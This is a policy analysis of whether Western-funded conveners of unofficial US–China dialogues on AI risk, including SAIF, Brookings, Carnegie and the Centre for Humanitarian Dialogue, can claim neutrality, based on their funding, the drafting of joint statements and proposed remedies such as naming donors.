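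A future Chinese withdrawal from the AI dialogues might also have little to do with who funds them. Chinese scientists stayed away from Pugwash for a generation, at a time when their government had ample political reasons to keep them at home. If Chinese scientists stopped attending IDAIS during a crisis over Taiwan, their absence would be no better evidence of how China sees SAIF's donors than their attendance is now.

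## Can a Western-funded convener claim to be neutral?

A Western-funded convener can fairly claim to have run an even-handed meeting if its Chinese guests had a real say over the agenda and the final text. A general claim to neutrality is much harder to defend, and the main American conveners mostly don't make one. They call themselves independent, which doesn't rule out taking their own country's side.

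### What the conveners claim

Brookings tells its staff not to let any outside party compromise the independence of its scholars' research. The Carnegie Endowment says it is independent and takes no policy positions of its own, and that donors may not approve drafts, choose a project's participants or influence its findings. Carnegie's promise is more useful for a dialogue than Brookings' because it covers who takes part as well as the research.

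The Safe AI Forum makes no comparable promise when it describes itself. It says its mission is to drive "global coordination that minimizes extreme AI risks" and make sure that everyone shares AI's benefits. None of the three organizations promises neutrality between the United States and China in these statements.

| Convener | Independence | Neutrality between the two countries | Acceptability in China |
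|---|---|---|---|
| SAIF | No known government donor, but a few like-minded philanthropists provide most of its known money | Plausible, though it is firmly committed to one view of which AI risks matter most | Tsinghua scientists and two Shanghai institutes have worked with it |
| Brookings | Formal protection for research, and many donors | Weak, because it convenes the American team in its own dialogue | 14 rounds with CISS |
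| Carnegie | Formal limits on donors, and many donors | Weak, because its scholars advise Washington on China | Co-hosted a workshop in Shanghai with CISS and others in 2025 |

Carnegie has ties to effective altruist donors, although it was absent from Open Philanthropy's grants up to 2020. In April 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended $443,732 over two years for AI governance research led by Matt Sheehan, according to Good Ventures' *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace — AI Governance Research (2025)*, which also mentions support in 2022. Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give money away and has ties to effective altruism, arranged a further $300,000. According to its *Reducing global risks*, the work includes Track II dialogues on extreme risks from advanced AI. These are probably the dialogues that Scott Singer convenes, though Founders Pledge doesn't name him.

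### Does foreign money defeat neutrality?

Donors help decide which meetings take place, so a programme can favour Western concerns even if the host treats every participant fairly.

A suspicious participant could also point to the donor's other projects. Founders Pledge says its members' money helped the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab present the first public evidence of how leading Chinese AI laboratories evade American chip controls. A Chinese expert at a Carnegie dialogue might reasonably wonder whether the donor values that research or the dialogue more.

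The best reply is that guests can observe a host's conduct much more easily than a donor's motives. To be even-handed, a convener could let each side add an agenda item without the other's consent, so CISS could have an hour on chip controls if it wanted one. The convener could also tell guests, before they accept, who is paying, and let either side block a sentence in the final text. IAPS's 2023 guidance similarly advised organisers to let participants feel that they are "co-creating" the results.

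The guest list is harder to balance. IAPS suggests inviting people from third countries so that the meeting feels less like a contest between two powers. But it notes that, apart from the United States and China, India is the only one of the ten countries producing the most AI research that is not a clear American ally. Adding experts from Britain, Canada and Japan could leave the Chinese participants more outnumbered.

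A convener also has only partial control over confidentiality. IAPS recommends the Chatham House Rule and suggests considering whether to keep some names from the public, but thinks hiding attendance from governments is neither possible nor desirable. A Chinese professor may have to file a report after the trip anyway. A convener should therefore promise only that its own staff will keep quiet and that the same rule applies to both delegations.

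Good conduct only partly answers the objection about money. It can make a meeting fair, but it can't make up for the meetings that never happened because no donor wanted to fund them. A convener that meets these standards can claim to have run a balanced dialogue, but it would need to cover a much broader set of topics to claim a balanced programme.

### The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue

The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (HD), the Swiss foundation that mediates in armed conflicts, is a good test of how much funding matters. It held its fifth round of AI talks with CISS in Munich on 10 February 2026. According to CISS (2026), more than 20 Chinese and European experts discussed the misuse of advanced AI by non-state actors. CISS met Brookings there over the next two days.

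HD makes stronger claims to neutrality than the American conveners do. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's *Annual report 2024* (2025) refers to "maintaining neutrality and independence" when describing its work in Syria. CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026), its joint report with HD on their talks, instead refers to "humanity, impartiality, and independence".

The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (HD) has mainly Western funding. *Mitigating War, Pursuing Peace* (2026), its report, gives its 2025 income as CHF 46.1 million and lists the European Union and 11 countries, seven of them NATO members, among its donors. HD therefore relies far more on Western governments than SAIF, which has no known government donor. HD's 2025 board included former ministers or senior diplomats from Germany, Norway, Sweden and the United States, but apparently nobody from mainland China.

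HD's Swiss base helps, since Switzerland belongs to neither NATO nor the European Union. It probably helps more in talks between China and the United States, neither of which is among HD's named donors. In the AI talks with CISS, the other side is Europe, and eight of HD's 11 donor countries are European. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's *Our donors* says most of HD's money is for particular projects, but HD doesn't say who pays for the AI talks.

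CISS seems to treat HD and Brookings in much the same way, and it names the two partners together in the introduction to its March 2026 collection on AI misuse. However, CISS and HD published a joint summary of their first four rounds, while CISS and Brookings wrote separate glossaries. The difference may reflect the subject more than trust in the host, because a general summary is easier to agree on than the definition of an autonomous weapon.

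Chinese institutions also work with HD on other sensitive subjects. In 2025 HD held a workshop in Beijing on maritime security between China and the United States, and trained a mediation body in Hong Kong that it describes as affiliated with the Chinese government. So Western government money has evidently not made HD unacceptable in China. But being based in Switzerland doesn't reassure every government. Russian authorities arrested Laurent Vinatier, who worked for HD, in Moscow in 2024 and held him until early 2026.

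The joint summary also shows how hard it is to give both sides an equal say over a text. In the English version, participants "identified a common set of risks", while in the Chinese version they only discussed risks. On two core points the Chinese is stronger, with a "highly consistent consensus" where the English has "consistent agreement". Careful editors could easily introduce such differences by accident, but readers of the two versions would get slightly different ideas of how far the experts agreed.

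Both versions call China and Europe two major forces for peace. The Chinese text puts "two major forces" in quotation marks because it is a stock phrase of Chinese diplomacy. The Chinese side evidently had some influence over the wording, which is encouraging for anyone worried that Western donors dictate the results.

### Is neutrality the wrong aim?

A convener close to Washington may be useful because it isn't neutral. For example, CISS might want to know whether the US government would accept a rule requiring human approval of every AI-assisted decision to launch a missile. A neutral Swiss host could pass the question on, but a former Pentagon official at Brookings could explain which offices would object and why. That official might also return to government in a few years.

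An insider's advice can also be more persuasive at home. If a Brookings scholar known for defending American interests tells the White House that a Chinese proposal deserves attention, officials have less reason to suspect the scholar of naivety. They would learn little from the same recommendation by a mediator who always favours compromise.

This argument works best for the military subjects that Brookings and CISS have discussed for years. IAPS advised organisers not to dwell on such subjects, because people tend to treat national security as a contest that one side must lose. That makes sense for SAIF, which asks scientists to set aside their countries' disputes and look at a shared technical problem. But experts on nuclear command already know that their countries are rivals, and may prefer to hear the other side's position from someone who understands it.

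Partial hosts also have disadvantages. Chinese guests will discount some of what they hear, and may suspect that the host is collecting information for its government. They may also wonder whether an American insider who describes a limit on policy is reporting a real one or just bargaining. The host can reduce these doubts by being frank. IAPS cites advice from the Track II literature that facilitators should be "impartial but not neutral", meaning that they treat everyone fairly but admit their own strong views. Brookings could comfortably adopt this description, and so could SAIF, which holds a strong view about AI risk even if it favours neither country.

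### When one side needs permission

Chinese participants usually need their employer's approval to attend, so an American may wonder whether a Tsinghua professor is free to disagree with Beijing. The Western convener needs a donor, so the professor may doubt its independence too and wonder what the American foundation wants for its money.

State approval of the Chinese guests doesn't make a Western host any fairer, and the host's own government can still influence it even if its funding is private. IAPS warned in 2023 that Chinese participants would on average have closer government ties than Americans, which might limit what they could say, but it still thought organisers should invite them.

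Information from American dialogues also reaches the government. Founders Pledge gave $429,000 for a twice-yearly forum at the US National Academy of Sciences where policymakers can learn what is happening in unofficial dialogues with China and Russia. It helped design the forum after current and former policymakers complained that they couldn't follow these dialogues. A Chinese official might well see the forum as the American counterpart of a Chinese professor's trip report, but an American scholar can usually decline to take part, while a Chinese professor may be breaking the rules by not reporting.

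### What can a convener claim about a joint statement?

The convener's choice of guests and the Chinese approval process both affect who signs a joint statement. Suppose 200 senior AI scientists work in China, and 40 of them think loss of control is among the most serious dangers. A convener who invites 15 of those 40 will get a unanimous statement. The convener would get the same statement if 180 of the 200 held that view, so readers can't tell from the unanimity how common the view is.

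The statement does show that some senior Chinese scientists are willing to voice the concern publicly. That can be valuable even if the convener isn't neutral. IAPS argued that a public statement could help prevent each country from neglecting safety in the belief that the other would never act. A few prominent names may be enough to weaken that belief.

| Claim | Is it fair? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
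| "Fifteen scientists based in China signed this text" | Yes | Anyone can check the list |
| "Senior scientists in both countries are worried about loss of control" | Yes | A few examples are enough |
| "Chinese experts agree that AI needs red lines" | No | The convener and the guests' employers both affected who came |
| "China supports these red lines" | No | The signatories did not speak for their government |
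| "Both sides drafted the text on equal terms" | Only with evidence | The convener would have to explain who wrote it and who could change it |

The press release for the first IDAIS referred to prominent scientists "from China and the West", a fair description of the signatories. The CISS–HD summary is also fairly restrained. It reports that the experts agreed that the risks were urgent and that dialogue should continue, but differed on other priorities. Such modest conclusions attract less attention than a list of red lines, but neither delegation is likely to disown them.

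Ideally a convener would publish a short note with each statement, saying who chose the guests, who wrote the first draft and who paid. The note should leave out individual approvals, because disclosing them could cause trouble for the participants.

### Why Washington is suspicious too

Conveners also have critics at home, as the Pugwash conferences did. Funding from the industrialist Cyrus Eaton seems to have damaged Pugwash's reputation in the United States, where people thought he was too friendly to communism. According to IAPS, some critics found Pugwash too communist and others too anti-communist. President Lyndon Johnson's administration avoided it for fear of political attacks.

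Carnegie has faced a newer version of the same charge. A report carried by the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that investigates nonprofits, alleged that Carnegie had employed at least 20 Chinese Communist Party members between 2015 and 2021, in Washington and at its joint centre with Tsinghua in Beijing. Republican members of Congress asked the Pentagon to stop funding Carnegie. Party membership is common among Chinese academics, so the number, even if right, is weak evidence that Beijing directed anyone's work. The joint centre might reassure a Chinese guest, but it was an obvious target for American critics.

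Money from a country outside the rivalry can also cause trouble. In 2022 John Allen, who had helped start the dialogue with CISS, resigned as president of Brookings after the FBI accused him of secretly lobbying for Qatar. The Nation's *The Government's Investigation Into a Brookings Ex-President Should Worry Think Tanks* reported that members of both parties soon introduced a bill to curb foreign influence. Allen denied wrongdoing, and prosecutors later closed the case without charges.

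Chinese money would be a risky way to reassure Beijing. If a Chinese foundation paid half the cost of a SAIF meeting, a Chinese official could no longer call it a purely Western project. But a congressional investigator could call the same payment evidence of Chinese influence over American AI policy, and SAIF might lose access to the officials it wants to reach in Washington. The older think tanks' rules make such a gift unlikely. The Carnegie Endowment's *Foundation and Government Giving* limits government money to "liberal democracies with aligned interests". Brookings examines a foreign funder's democratic status and respect for human rights, among other things.

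Arguments that reassure Washington can also alarm Beijing. In July 2026, Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, defended official AI talks because they show Americans what China is doing. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that she asked how the United States could otherwise understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". She meant talks between governments, but Chinese security officials could easily quote her against unofficial ones.

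Limiting what participants discuss may reassure both governments. IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs*, a later brief that seems to date from 2024, lists subjects unlikely to reveal how to build dangerous systems or how capable a country's models are. They include lessons from regulation, ways of organising safety tests, and an AI equivalent of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member countries restrict nuclear exports. The last topic is less neutral than it looks, because an American may see such a group as a way to keep dangerous technology from terrorists, while a Chinese engineer may see it as another set of chip controls.

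### Which remedies are worth their cost?

Publishing donors' names takes little effort and is worth doing, even though it gives critics something to quote. Brookings' *Donor guidelines* bar governments and companies from giving anonymously and commit it to naming anyone who funds a particular event. The Carnegie Endowment publishes a list of donors every year but sometimes agrees to keep a name private. Its partners are not always more open. Carnegie Corporation of New York, a separate grantmaker, lists a $190,000 award to the Endowment for a project on China and the West, with two named supporters and "Other Funder(s)". For a dialogue, a line in the invitation naming the funders would be more useful than an annual list, and it would help a Chinese professor whose university may ask who is paying.

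**Mixing donors** helps a convener's claim to neutrality only if the donors want different things. One of the two named supporters of that $190,000 award is Longview Philanthropy, which shares many of Coefficient Giving's concerns. Five such donors would make a convener less dependent on any one of them but would probably favor the same agenda. Non-Western money could widen the range of views, though the Qatar affair shows that it also has risks. A foundation in Singapore might be the best choice, since the city has good relations with both countries, but conveners would have to persuade one to fund this work.

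**Paying separately** has the best chance of satisfying both governments. CISS would pay for its own team's flights and hotels, Brookings would pay for the Americans, and they would split the cost of the room. This would keep Chinese money out of an American nonprofit and spare Chinese scholars from accepting free trips from foreigners. But Chinese institutions would gain even more control over who attends, and young researchers without travel budgets might be unable to go. The arrangement would therefore suit two established think tanks better than IDAIS, which invites individual scientists.

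**Barring donors from the agenda** is necessary but easy to overrate, because a donor who helps create a dialogue has less need to interfere in it later. Carnegie's rule stops donors from choosing participants, but Founders Pledge says it began working with Carnegie in December 2024 "to develop a project" on AI risk, and that it creates projects when good ones don't exist. A convener could compensate by reserving part of each agenda for subjects the Chinese side chooses, including ones the donor would not have funded.

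**Separating dialogue from advocacy** is the most demanding remedy. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) shows why it might be useful. IST has a project to strengthen chip controls, and Founders Pledge's *Reducing global catastrophic risks* lists a pilot grant to IST for US–China dialogues in 2025. A Chinese participant could reasonably wonder whether a remark about computing power might end up in a paper on enforcing those controls.

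A full separation would be impractical for a small nonprofit and would harm Brookings and Carnegie, whose guests come partly to meet people with influence in Washington. A lighter version seems reasonable, in which nobody campaigning for export controls chairs a session on them and nobody uses what they hear at a dialogue to argue for restrictions on the guests' employers. The Chatham House Rule would permit such use as long as the speaker stayed anonymous, so the convener would need its own rule against it.
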